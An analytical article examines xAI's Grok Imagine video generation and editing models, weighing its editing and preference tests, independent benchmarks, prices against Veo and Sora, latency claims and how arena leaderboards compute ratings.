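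xAI does not mention Aurora in its launch announcement, its three posts about 1.5 or its guides to the video models. ImagineArt presents the model's speed, about 17 seconds per clip, as something that no diffusion model can match. That is weak evidence, because distillation can make a diffusion model many times faster. Ethan He's recollection that the team began with no video model does not settle the matter either, since xAI could have built one on top of its image model. When a host said that Grok's image generator did not seem to combine a language model with diffusion, he replied that he could not comment. The Aurora attribution is best treated as unconfirmed.

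### Tests of motion and instruction following

Google tested Grok Imagine's image-to-video generation against its own model, Gemini Omni Flash, by having people compare clips made from 355 pairs of images and prompts in the VBench I2V test set. The DeepLearning.AI article *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* reports that Omni Flash, Grok-Imagine-Video and Kling tied for first place. Google had an interest in winning outright, so its report of a tie is better evidence for Grok Imagine than a similar result from xAI would be. The name "Grok-Imagine-Video" suggests that Google tested the January model.

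Google's model did better on MovieGenBench, a public set of 1,003 prompts from Meta, ranking first in both overall preference and instruction following. Models may score closer together on image-to-video because they all start from the same picture and have less to generate.

Raters may also choose the prettier of two clips even if the ball in it falls too slowly, so the tie in overall preference gives little information about physics. Researchers could test xAI's claim that 1.5 has "more believable weight and momentum" by generating many clips of falling or colliding objects with both models and comparing the movements with those of real objects. xAI published no such comparison when it released 1.5.

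## Editing existing video and the test behind the claim

Developers can edit existing footage by sending it to a separate endpoint, `/v1/videos/edits`, with a written instruction. The job then runs like any other, and the model returns a new version of the whole clip.

According to xAI's developer guide *Video Editing*, the source must be an MP4 file of at most 8.7 seconds. The edited clip keeps the source's duration, aspect ratio and resolution, so the settings for these do not apply. Resolution is capped at 720p, and xAI downsizes 1080p sources to fit. xAI warns that an edit takes longer to process than a new clip.

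Editing has a shorter length limit than generation. The API's default eight-second clip fits, but a 15-second clip is too long, so a developer would have to cut it in two, edit each half and join the results. Because the model edits each half separately, a jacket recoloured dark red could change shade at the join.

As of November 2026, only the January model could edit video, so a 1080p clip generated with the 1.5 model comes back at 720p after editing. Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, accepts source videos of 2 to 30 seconds, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Video Editing*, so developers can use it for longer footage.

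### What developers can ask for

Besides prop swaps, changes of season, recolouring and animated line drawings, xAI advertised adding or removing objects and redrawing footage in another visual style.

xAI also invited customers to animate a character with their own performance. The editing guide describes only a source video and a prompt, so the developer would presumably film the performance and describe the character in words. Seedance 2.5 also accepts pictures of a new subject, which gives the developer more control over how it looks.

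xAI recommends stating what must not change. One of its sample prompts asks for a red dress and then tells the model to preserve the woman's face, hands, pose and background. This helps because many instructions are ambiguous. If a developer asks for winter, the model has to decide whether the people in the scene should now be wearing coats.

### Two edits in a row

An earlier version of the guide included an xAI sample program that chains edits. The model first adds a party hat to a person. The program then sends the edited clip back twice, once to add sunglasses and once to add a scarf, which produces two clips that both include the hat.

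Suppose the first edit adds a good hat but slightly changes the person's hairline. The second edit uses that clip as its source, without the original footage, so the model treats the new hairline as something to preserve. The second edit may also introduce a mistake of its own, such as a blurred earring. The resulting clip then has both faults, and a third edit would start from it. If each edit had an 80% chance of leaving the rest of the picture intact, two in a row would have a 64% chance and three about 51%.

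The developer can check the hat clip before ordering the next edits, since any fault in it will probably appear in both versions. The developer could also ask for the hat and sunglasses in one instruction, so that the footage goes through the model only once, but the model may then fail to make both changes. *CoVEBench* (2026), which tested ten other video editors on complex instructions, found that they completed all the requested changes much less reliably than their scores for following instructions suggested.

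By November, xAI had removed the chain of edits from its guide without giving a reason, keeping only an example in which three edits start from the same original. Edits can still be chained, because an edited clip is short enough to serve as a new source.

### xAI's preference test

xAI called the January model "a breakthrough video editing model" on the strength of its side-by-side test against Kling o1 and Runway's Aleph, which left out Veo and Sora. All clips were 1280 by 720 pixels, and each model produced one clip per instruction, so xAI could not pick the best of several attempts.

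The raters preferred Grok Imagine in every category:

| Category | Against Kling o1 | Against Aleph |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57% to 43% | 64.1% to 35.9% |
| Instruction following | 53.1% to 46.9% | 57.4% to 42.6% |
| Consistency | 60.6% to 39.4% | 63.1% to 36.9% |

The overall figure is not an average of the other two, because against Aleph it is higher than both. Against Kling o1 it looks like their average, which would be 56.9%. The raters probably gave a separate overall verdict and considered other qualities, such as how good the picture looked. xAI published no separate score for picture quality.

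xAI also does not define "consistency". It could mean that the edited clip stays faithful to the source, or that objects look the same from one frame to the next. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. If it turned a street scene into a steady, flawless shot of a different street, the frames would match each other but not the original.

### What IVEBench contains

The footage and instructions came from *IVEBench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a public test set for video editing. It contains 600 source videos, each paired with one instruction that a language model drafted and people checked. The videos run from 32 to 1,024 frames.

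The instructions cover eight kinds of edit, divided into 35 subcategories:

| Kind of edit | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 11 | Turn the video into a watercolour |
| Subject | 3 | Remove a child |
| Attribute | 3 | Make the sky deep red |
| Subject motion | 2 | Make a man stand up and stretch |
| Camera motion | 7 | Circle around a tram |
| Camera angle | 4 | View the scene from above |
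| Quantity | 2 | Reduce the flowers to one |
| Visual effect | 3 | Turn a man into sand that blows away |

IVEBench normally scores the results automatically, using 12 measures in three groups. The first group measures the quality of the edited video, including flicker, smoothness of motion and sharpness. The second measures whether the model followed the instruction. For example, an AI model that can interpret video rates the edit from one to five, and an object detector counts objects such as flowers. The third compares the edited video with the source, partly by tracking points through both to check whether the original movement was preserved.

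xAI kept the test material but replaced the 12 measures with human preferences. That is a reasonable choice, because people are the ones who will watch the clips and they can notice faults that no measure covers. It also means that xAI's percentages are not IVEBench scores, and nobody can compare them with the scores that Chen and colleagues published for eight other editors.

Chen and colleagues also used human raters, to check that their automatic measures agreed with people's judgement. They reported using 30 source videos and 30 trained raters, counted a tie as half a win for each model, and measured how far the raters agreed. xAI gave none of these details, and it did not say who its raters were or whether they knew which model had made each clip.

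It is also unclear how much of IVEBench xAI used. Even at 60 frames per second, a video of 1,024 frames lasts 17 seconds, about twice the editing endpoint's limit. If the same limit applied in the test, xAI must have shortened the longest videos or left them out.

### How many comparisons the result needs

A 57% preference could be strong evidence or the result of chance, depending on the number of comparisons. If 57 of 100 raters choose Grok Imagine, raters overall could easily be evenly split, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads 57 times in 100.

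The usual check is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true preferences that fit the result reasonably well. For a preference *p* measured in *n* independent comparisons, the interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

To rule out an even split, the lower end has to be above 50%. With *p* = 0.57, the part after the ± sign must therefore be smaller than 0.07:

*n* > (1.96 / 0.07)² × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 192

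xAI would need roughly 200 comparisons to support its overall result against Kling o1. The same calculation for the other figures gives very different requirements:

| Result | Preference for Grok Imagine | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph, overall | 64.1% | 45 |
| Aleph, consistency | 63.1% | 53 |
| Kling o1, consistency | 60.6% | 82 |
| Aleph, instruction following | 57.4% | 172 |
| Kling o1, overall | 57% | 193 |
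| Kling o1, instruction following | 53.1% | 996 |

If xAI used all 600 IVEBench instructions and got one judgement on each, the confidence intervals for five of the six results would exclude 50%, an even split. The interval for instruction following against Kling o1 would include it, running from about 49% to 57%. xAI may have collected more judgements, but without a count, the claim that Grok Imagine follows instructions better than Kling o1 is unproven.

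The comparisons also have to be independent. If ten people judge the same 20 pairs of clips, xAI gets 200 votes but has tested only 20 edits. One bad failure by Kling could account for ten of those votes.

How xAI handled ties could also change the result. Each pair of percentages adds up to 100, so xAI either made raters choose, discarded the ties or split them between the models. For example, 200 comparisons might produce 57 wins for Grok Imagine, 43 for Kling o1 and 100 ties. If xAI discarded the ties, it would report 57%, based on the 100 decisive comparisons. If it counted each tie as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did, it would report 53.5%.

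### Independent tests of the January model

*VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026), the most detailed outside test, ran ten video editors on 300 clip-and-instruction pairs. It cites xAI's January announcement as its source for Grok Imagine. The test included Kling o1 and its successor, Kling o3 Omni, and used Gen-4.5 rather than Aleph for Runway.

An AI model trained to predict human ratings scored these 300 edits. It gave each edit three scores from 1 to 4, for following the instruction, for visual quality and for leaving the rest of the clip alone. Trained annotators had first scored 5,049 edited videos, and Gao and colleagues used most of those scores to train the model. For pairs of edits of the same clip, the model's ranking matched the human ranking 87% of the time.

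| Editor | Instruction | Visual quality | Rest left alone | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling o3 Omni | 3.033 | 3.588 | 3.043 | 3.057 |
| Kling o1 | 3.040 | 3.534 | 2.976 | 2.985 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 2.817 | 3.319 | 2.923 | 2.912 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.811 | 3.421 | 3.088 | 2.766 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.606 | 3.346 | 3.376 | 2.723 |
| Luma Ray 3 | 2.702 | 3.403 | 2.705 | 2.717 |

Grok Imagine came fifth on the main score, almost level with Luma Ray 3. It was the best of the ten at leaving the rest of the clip unchanged, which fits xAI's 60.6% for consistency against Kling o1, if xAI used "consistency" to mean faithfulness to the source. However, it came sixth on following instructions, well behind Kling o1. This conflicts with xAI's own result for instruction following, which was the weakest it reported.

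An editor can leave the rest of a clip alone by doing nothing at all. If a developer asks for an apple to become a banana and gets the original video back, the edit scores 1 for the instruction but 4 for each of the other two. Its plain average is 3, the same as for an edit that scores 3 on everything. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the scores instead of adding them:

main score = 1 + 3 × (*i*² × *r* × *e*)^(1/4)

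Here *i*, *r* and *e* are the scores for following the instruction, visual quality and leaving the rest unchanged, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The unchanged apple has *i* = 0, so its main score is 1. The edit that scored 3 on all three still gets 3. If the three scores had simply been averaged, Grok Imagine would have come third.

The examples on the project's website show where it succeeds and fails. Gao and colleagues give human scores for each, listed here in the order instruction, visual quality and rest left alone:

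| Requested edit | Grok Imagine | Kling |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a city background | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Remove a walking woman | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Turn a red trailer yellow | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Add colour to a black-and-white scene | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Zoom in on distant mountains | 1, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Make a hedgehog crawl along a branch | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |

Six hand-picked examples can't show which editor is better, but the failed zoom is consistent with the wider results, in which Grok Imagine did well on styles, objects and visual effects, and worse on camera movement. Developers have good reason to try it for replacing a background, but another tool would be a better choice for adding a new camera move.

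The January model did better in rankings based on people's votes. On Design Arena, a site where users choose between two models' outputs, the 480p version initially ranked third with a score of 1253, behind Kling o1 (1278) and Aleph (1256), according to the website Aigazine. On the usual scale for such scores, Kling o1's 25-point lead means it would win about 54% of direct contests with Grok Imagine. Grok Imagine had the highest win rate, at 66%, but the score also depends on the strength of the opponents.

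Grok Imagine later passed both rivals with a score of 1281, Aigazine reported. Basenor's *Grok Imagine Hits #1 in Video Editing* dates xAI's announcement of first place to 15 March 2026. Grok Imagine also ranked first, with Kling o3 Pro second, when the team behind Chatbot Arena, another voting site, opened a video editing ranking, according to VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*.

These rankings support xAI's claim that people like the edits, although the rankings come from promotional posts and secondary reports. Their disagreement with VEFX-Bench may reflect different tasks. If voters mostly ask for new outfits and backgrounds, they will rarely see the model fail at a camera move.

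The lead is harder to establish later in the year. By August, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was first in Artificial Analysis's ranking for editing with sound, with 5,225 votes, according to the AI platform Atlas Cloud. The current version of that test uses 217 source clips and includes changes to speech and sound effects, according to Artificial Analysis's *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. It shows output at up to 1080p, which would put the January model at a disadvantage because its limit is 720p. That limit made no difference in xAI's own test.

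## What a video costs and how long it takes

xAI charged $0.05 per second of finished video at 480p and $0.07 at 720p, according to its page for the January model. A minute of 720p video therefore cost $4.20, including sound. Customers also paid $0.002 for each picture and $0.01 for each second of footage they sent. xAI described its price for extending clips as a promotional rate that could change.

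In the apps, X's Basic and Premium users could generate clips for free, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

### Three bills

| Job at 720p | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-second clip from a prompt | 10 × $0.07 | $0.70 |
| One edit of an 8-second clip | 8 × $0.07 + 8 × $0.01 | $0.64 |
| Eight 8-second variants from one photograph | 8 × (8 × $0.07 + $0.002) | $4.50 |

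The first bill is for the clip of the fox on the frozen lake, which would cost $0.50 at 480p, or 29% less. That is a small saving for a draft, especially since requesting it again at 720p would probably produce a different clip rather than a sharper copy of the first.

An edit costs 14% more than a new clip of the same length, because the customer pays for both the input and the output footage. Both charges apply again to every further edit. Adding a hat in one request and sunglasses in the next would cost $1.28 in total.

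In the third job, the online shop orders eight versions of a product clip and keeps the best one, so each finished clip costs $4.50. Picture charges make up less than two cents of that. For all ten thousand products, one attempt each would cost $5,620, and eight each would cost about $45,000. The number of attempts affects the bill far more than resolution does.

xAI lists version 1.5 as supporting batch requests but gives no batch price for it, so batching may not reduce the bill.

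### What Veo and Sora cost at launch

*xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* compared Grok Imagine's $4.20 a minute with $12 for Veo 3.1 Preview and $30 for Sora 2 Pro, all with sound. The Rundown AI's *xAI's Grok Imagine climbs the leaderboards* gave the same three prices in launch week. At those prices, Grok Imagine cost about a third as much as Veo and a seventh as much as Sora. Both comparisons need correcting, in opposite directions.

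The $12-a-minute price for Veo is probably for silent video. On 26 March 2026, two months after the launch, Google charged $0.40 a second for Veo 3.1 with sound, or $24 a minute. The $12 price equals $0.20 a second, which is what Pika, a reseller of Google's models, charges for Veo 3.1 without sound. LLM Gateway's *Veo 3.1* also gives a range of $0.20 to $0.40 a second for the model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

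The $30-a-minute price for Sora 2 Pro is for video at 1792 by 1024 pixels, twice as many pixels per frame as Grok Imagine's. OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* lists $0.50 a second at that size, $0.30 at 720p and $0.70 at 1080p. A minute at 720p therefore cost $18. Standard Sora 2 was much cheaper, at $0.10 a second according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*.

The next table compares the models at the same resolution and with sound.

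| Model at 720p | Per second | Per minute | 8-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (January model) | $0.07 | $4.20 | $0.56 |
| Sora 2 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.15 | $9.00 | $1.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $0.30 | $18.00 | $2.40 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $24.00 | $3.20 |

Veo 3, which xAI included in its launch table, also cost $0.40 a second. Grok Imagine was cheaper than all four of the Google and OpenAI models in that table, which supports xAI's claim about cost. But it was only three cents a second cheaper than standard Sora 2, a model most coverage left out. Kling 2.5 Turbo cost the same as Grok Imagine but did not include sound at that price.

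In August 2026, OpenAI listed a second set of Sora prices at half the standard rates, presumably for customers willing to wait for batch jobs. At that discount, Sora 2 would have cost $0.05 a second, less than Grok Imagine at 720p, but OpenAI may not have offered the discount in January.

### The price of a usable clip

A price per second does not show how much a developer will spend to get a clip worth keeping. If a share *a* of attempts is good enough, the developer needs 1/*a* attempts on average. With a price of *p* per attempt:

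cost per usable clip = *p* / *a*

If one in four of Grok Imagine's 8-second clips is usable, the average cost of a usable clip is $0.56 / 0.25 = $2.24.

A more expensive model costs less per usable clip if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. Veo 3.1 Fast cost 2.1 times as much as Grok Imagine at launch, so it had to succeed more than 2.1 times as often. That could happen with a difficult shot. If Grok Imagine succeeded in one of ten attempts and Veo 3.1 Fast in three, a usable clip would cost $5.60 with Grok Imagine and $4.00 with Veo 3.1 Fast.

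On easier shots, the more expensive models have less chance to make up for their price by succeeding more often, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. If Grok Imagine gets more than half its attempts right, Veo 3.1 Fast cannot be cheaper per usable clip, even if every clip it makes is perfect. The table gives this threshold for each rival at launch prices.

| Rival | How many times as often it must succeed | Grok Imagine success rate above which it cannot be cheaper |
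|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.1 | 47% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 4.3 | 23% |
| Veo 3.1 | 5.7 | 18% |

xAI published no success rates with its launch, and a ranking score cannot replace them, because voters may prefer one clip to another and still consider both unusable. A developer would have to run a few dozen typical prompts through each model and count the clips that pass.

The calculation also leaves out the person who watches the clips. If checking one costs *r*, the formula becomes:

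cost per usable clip = (*p* + *r*) / *a*

Paying someone $30 an hour to spend a minute checking each clip adds $0.50 per attempt, almost as much as the Grok Imagine clip itself. Suppose Grok Imagine succeeds 30% of the time and Veo 3.1 Fast 55%. Grok Imagine is cheaper per successful clip when only API charges are counted, at $1.87 against $2.18, but Veo 3.1 Fast is cheaper when checking is included, at $3.09 against $3.53. Low API prices therefore matter most to customers who check their clips quickly or not at all.

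Moderation can also add to the cost. EmpirioLabs, which resells version 1.5, says customers still pay for a clip that the content filter blocks after the model has made it, and attributes this to xAI's usage policy. EmpirioLabs does not charge for requests that fail before any video exists. If the filter blocked one finished clip in ten, the average cost of a usable clip would rise by 11%.

### Prices in late 2026

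xAI charged more for the successor. On 29 November 2026, xAI listed version 1.5 at $0.08 a second for 480p, $0.14 for 720p and $0.25 for 1080p. At 720p, that is twice the January model's price. The charge for each input picture rose from $0.002 to $0.01, while the preset voices are free. A 15-second clip at 720p with the maximum of 14 reference pictures costs $2.24, of which the pictures account for $0.14.

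By contrast, Google's prices fell. Google's *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model* announced a version that cost less than half as much as Veo 3.1 Fast and ran at the same speed, along with a price cut for Fast from 7 April. By 11 October, Google was charging a third less for Fast at 720p than it had in March, and it also offered the newer Gemini Omni Flash at about $0.10 a second.

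| Model | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | 8-second clip at 720p | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | $0.14 | $0.25 | $1.12 | 29 November 2026 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | about $0.10 | Not listed | about $0.81 | 11 October 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $3.20 | 11 October 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.80 | 11 October 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.40 | 11 October 2026 |

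OpenAI no longer competes on price, since it shut down its video API on 24 September.

Version 1.5 was more expensive than every Google model in the table except standard Veo 3.1. The difference was largest at 1080p, where it cost more than twice as much as Veo 3.1 Fast and three times as much as Lite. Even the January model's launch price of $0.07 would no longer have been the lowest. Developers who chose 1.5 over the cheaper models needed a reason other than price, such as its picture quality or its support for 14 reference images.

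xAI offers 1.5-lite for customers who mainly want a low price. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, dated 13 November, lists it at "from $0.02 / sec". That rate presumably applies to 480p, as the lowest rate for version 1.5 does, so it is not directly comparable with Google's 720p prices. An 8-second clip at that rate costs $0.16, and the shop could try all ten thousand products for about $1,600, plus any charge for the photographs. Version 1.5 costs four times as much at 480p, so it can only be cheaper per usable clip if 1.5-lite fails more than three-quarters of the time.

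Developers who look up prices on comparison sites should check which resolution the prices are for. Artificial Analysis says in its methodology that it uses the 1080p price where a model offers 1080p, but the API charts in its *Video Model Comparisons* use a five-second clip at 720p. Version 1.5 costs $15.00 a minute at 1080p and $8.40 at 720p.

### Rejecting stills instead of clips

With version 1.5, a developer can save money by approving the opening picture before paying for the animation. xAI's image generator cost $0.04 per picture in November, while an 8-second clip at 720p cost $1.12.

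Suppose one picture in four has a good composition, and half the clips that start from a good picture move properly. If the developer generates video directly from text, the composition and the motion both have to be right in the same request. That happens one time in eight, so at $1.12 per request, a usable clip costs $1.12 / 0.125 = $8.96 on average.

If the developer generates the pictures separately, a good one costs $0.04 / 0.25 = $0.16 on average. Animating it costs $1.13 per attempt, including the input charge, and takes two attempts on average, which brings the total to $2.42. The developer saves nearly three-quarters because a bad composition wastes four cents instead of more than a dollar. The saving would be smaller if most failures came from the movement, which costs the same to retry either way.

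### How xAI measured waiting time

For its launch charts, xAI timed each model on the same 10 prompts, running each prompt 10 times to allow for variation between runs. Every clip was eight seconds long at 720p. xAI measured the whole wait through the API, polling once a second.

xAI reported the median, also called P50. To find it, one sorts the 100 times from shortest to longest and takes the middle, so that half the clips arrived sooner and half later. A few very slow clips hardly affect it. If 90 clips took one minute and 10 took ten minutes, the median would be one minute, while the average would be almost two.

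The median describes a typical wait, but a developer also needs to know how long slow clips take. When a program requests eight clips at once and its user wants to compare them all, the user has to wait for the slowest one. If the times are independent, the chance that all eight finish within the median is 1 in 256. xAI gave no figure for the slower clips, such as the time within which 95% were ready.

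xAI did not reach all the models in the same way. It used its own API for Grok Imagine, Google's Vertex API for Veo and OpenAI's API for Sora. It ran every other model through Fal, which was also one of its launch partners.

Using Fal could have made some of the other models look slower. A reseller has to receive the request, pass it on if another company runs the model, and collect the result, and the request may wait in a queue. The comparisons with Veo and Sora don't have this problem, because xAI bought those clips directly from the models' makers. A developer who bought directly from specialists such as Kling and Runway might have waited less than xAI did.

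Traffic also affects waiting times. Google and OpenAI were already serving paying customers, while xAI was just opening its video service to outside developers. xAI does not give the dates or times of its tests. If it ran them before the public launch, Grok Imagine may have had shorter queues than later customers faced.

### Independent timings

Artificial Analysis timed several of the same models. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported the resulting averages around the time of the launch, but not the length of the clips.

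| Model | Average time | Time relative to Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39.1 seconds | 0.36 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89.2 seconds | 0.81 |
| Grok Imagine | 110.1 seconds | 1 |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167.1 seconds | 1.52 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 448.4 seconds | 4.07 |

These results support xAI's claim to be much faster than Sora 2 Pro. Heavy traffic at OpenAI or a slightly different clip length would not explain so wide a gap. The results do not test xAI's claim about Google, because the article gave no time for Veo.

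They also contradict xAI's statement on X that it had "the world's fastest" video API. Kling's lead is small enough that different settings might explain it, and its clips may have taken less computation if they were silent. Vidu Q2's lead is much larger. Grok Imagine would have been as fast per second of video only if Vidu's clips were about a third as long as its own. That is unlikely, because Artificial Analysis now uses one standard length for every model that supports it.

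Artificial Analysis's current method also differs from xAI's. It takes the median time over the previous three days, by default for a 10-second clip at 1080p, and includes the time needed to download the finished file. The January settings may have been different. Longer clips and downloads would increase the times for every model, so times from the two tests are not directly comparable. But they would not normally make Vidu Q2 appear faster than Grok Imagine if it were actually slower.

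The "world's fastest" claim was therefore false on the best outside evidence. In its announcement, xAI claimed, more defensibly, that Grok Imagine combined speed with a high ranking. Some coverage confused the two claims. For example, Latent Space's launch-week newsletter, *SpaceXai Grok Imagine API*, had "Best Pricing and Latency" in its headline.

WaveSpeedAI, a reseller, reports that text-to-video requests to the January model take around 130 seconds on average on its platform, about 20 seconds longer than Artificial Analysis measured. The difference could come from the reseller's own queue or from customers ordering longer clips. Both figures are far above the 17 seconds per clip that ImagineArt advertises. Developers who build on the January model can expect a wait of about two minutes per request.

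### Paying more to wait less

Failed attempts increase the waiting time and the cost by the same factor. If 30% of clips are usable and each takes 110 seconds, a developer who orders one at a time will wait just over six minutes on average for a usable one. If the clips are 8 seconds long, each usable one will cost $1.87 on average.

Ordering eight clips at once costs $4.48 but gives a 94% chance that at least one is usable (1 − 0.7⁸). All eight should arrive in little more time than a single clip, unless one is unusually slow. The developer pays about $2.60 extra to save several minutes, which is worthwhile if a designer is waiting for the result but not if a program is working through a catalogue overnight.

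xAI presented its low price as a way for customers to "explore multiple directions in parallel". Any model that accepts several jobs at once can be used this way, but eight clips from Veo 3.1 would have cost $25.60 at launch. For someone who runs jobs in parallel, the January model's low price shortened the wait more than its speed did.

### The speed of version 1.5

When version 1.5 left preview on 16 June 2026, xAI said that Video 1.5 Fast produced a 6-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40 with the previous model. It described this as almost doubling the speed. Going from 40 seconds to 25 makes a model 1.6 times as fast, so the speed almost doubled only if the previous model took close to 50 seconds.

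The 25-second figure is for Video 1.5 Fast, the app variant, and xAI's announcement gave no separate time for the API model. Secondary reports that quote 25 seconds as the API's speed are therefore wrong, although the mistake is easy to make because a chart in xAI's post labels the new model simply "Grok Imagine Video 1.5".

App times can also differ widely from API measurements. The older model took 40 seconds to make a 6-second clip in the app, so a 10-second clip would take about 67 seconds if the time rose in proportion to the length. Artificial Analysis measured 110 seconds for the January model. Longer queues, a different setup in the apps or download time could all contribute to the difference. The 25-second figure therefore cannot show that the API had overtaken Vidu Q2, which took 39 seconds.

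Developers who use 1.5 for text-to-video also have to wait while xAI generates a still image first. xAI's June figure does not include that wait, because it was for a model that started from a supplied picture.

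## How the model's quality was ranked

xAI based its claim to lead on quality on a ranking that Artificial Analysis builds from people's votes, and it added charts of scores from LMArena. Researchers call such sites arenas. LMArena began as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, for comparing chatbots, and now calls itself Arena.

An arena does not measure realism or sharpness directly. It estimates how models compare from many people's choices between pairs of clips.

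### From one vote to a rating

According to Arena's user guide (2026), the user logs in and types a prompt, such as the one about a fox on a frozen lake, or uploads a picture to animate. The site sends the request to two models and, within about ten minutes, shows both clips without naming the models. The user has to watch both before voting. Arena limits each user to two generations in 24 hours.

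A single vote proves little, since one model may have been unlucky with the fox. The site therefore pools the votes and gives each model a rating, *R*. The difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

When two models have equal ratings, people are expected to choose each one half the time. They are expected to choose a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91% of the time. Only the difference between ratings matters, so each arena can use its own baseline. A score of 1,100 on one site therefore cannot be compared with 1,400 on another.

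The formula comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. Chatbot Arena originally adjusted its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after a game. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. LMSYS said this made the ratings much more stable. Frequent adjustment suits chess players, who improve between games, but a released model normally stays the same, so there is no reason for recent votes to count more.

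Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and model B to model C in 60 of another 100. The fit puts A about 70 points above B, and B about 70 above C. It then predicts that people would prefer A to C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. The prediction could be wrong if C is especially good at something A does badly, because each model has only one overall rating.

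Uneven vote counts can also make rankings less accurate. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that tested rating systems on two sets of votes about AI models. The study found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. In March 2026, xAI's video model had six times as many text-to-video votes on Arena as the leading model. LMArena says its ranking software reweights votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

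### How the two arenas differ

| | Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | Arena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | Its own: 1,000 with sound, 500 without | Written by users |
| Voters | Screened private evaluators | Logged-in members of the public |
| Usual clip length | 10 seconds | 5 to 8 seconds |
| Sound | Separate rankings with and without | One ranking, in which some clips are silent |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval and range of ranks | 95% interval and range of ranks |

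Artificial Analysis writes its prompts to cover ten uses, such as advertising and property tours, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip-sync. It samples the combinations evenly so that one popular kind of request cannot dominate the result. Evaluators see short hints about what to look for and cannot vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. About one matchup in five has a strong consensus answer and serves as a check. The company discards all the votes from a session that fails these checks.

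Arena's prompts are closer to what people ask for when they choose their own prompts. This makes the ranking more useful to a developer whose customers resemble Arena's users than to one who makes furniture advertisements.

Artificial Analysis and Arena also treat sound differently. For its rankings with sound, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones and evens out the volume so that no model wins by being louder. On Arena, a clip with dialogue can be compared with a silent one. Sound appears to help clips win votes there. Arena's image-to-video ranking of 1 December 2026 listed Veo 3 with audio in 23rd place and plain Veo 3 in 33rd.

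### The launch evidence

xAI published only ranks in its launch table, and only for its own model and those of Google and OpenAI. The next table sets them beside the LMArena scores that *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported soon afterwards.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | LMArena, text-to-video | LMArena, image-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 1st | 4th (1,362) | 1st (1,400) |
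| Veo 3.1 | Not in xAI's table | 1,371 | 1,395 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 4th | Not reported | Not reported |
| Veo 3 | 5th | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sora 2 Pro | 9th | 1,369 | Not reported |
| Sora 2 | 12th | Not reported | Not reported |

xAI's table omits the models in second and third place, as well as the standard version of Google's Veo 3.1, which was the more expensive one. According to the same article, Grok Imagine ranked ahead of "Google Veo 3.1" on Artificial Analysis, but the article does not specify which version.

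On LMArena, Grok Imagine trailed Veo 3.1 by nine points in text-to-video. Under the rating formula, that gap means voters would prefer Veo about 51% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice in ordinary use. Grok Imagine's five-point lead in image-to-video is even smaller.

In Arena's text-to-video ranking of 27 January, the day before the launch, xAI's model was fourth with 1,357 points, plus or minus 12. Google's model led with 1,370, plus or minus 14, so the two score ranges overlapped.

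Arena turns such intervals into a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. No interval lay entirely above that of xAI's model, and six others reached above 1,345, the bottom of its interval, so its rank spread ran from first to seventh. Arena's voters had not shown that it was worse than Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 Pro, or that it was better than standard Sora 2, which was in seventh place.

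In image-to-video, resolution made more difference than the choice between xAI and Google. On 10 February, one xAI entry was first in Arena's ranking with 1,402, the leading Google model had 1,401, and another xAI entry was sixth with 1,380. The two xAI entries were presumably the 720p and 480p versions of the same model, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists as added on 4 February and 28 January respectively.

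xAI changed the date of its LMArena data from 28 January to 4 February. This update can hardly have changed the text-to-video result, since the reported score of 1,362 is only five points above Arena's figure from before the launch.

xAI did not say whether its model ranked first on Artificial Analysis for clips with sound or without. It was probably without, because one of the models just behind it, Kling 2.5 Turbo, was sold as a silent model. If so, xAI used a ranking of silent clips to support a claim about "native video-audio generation".

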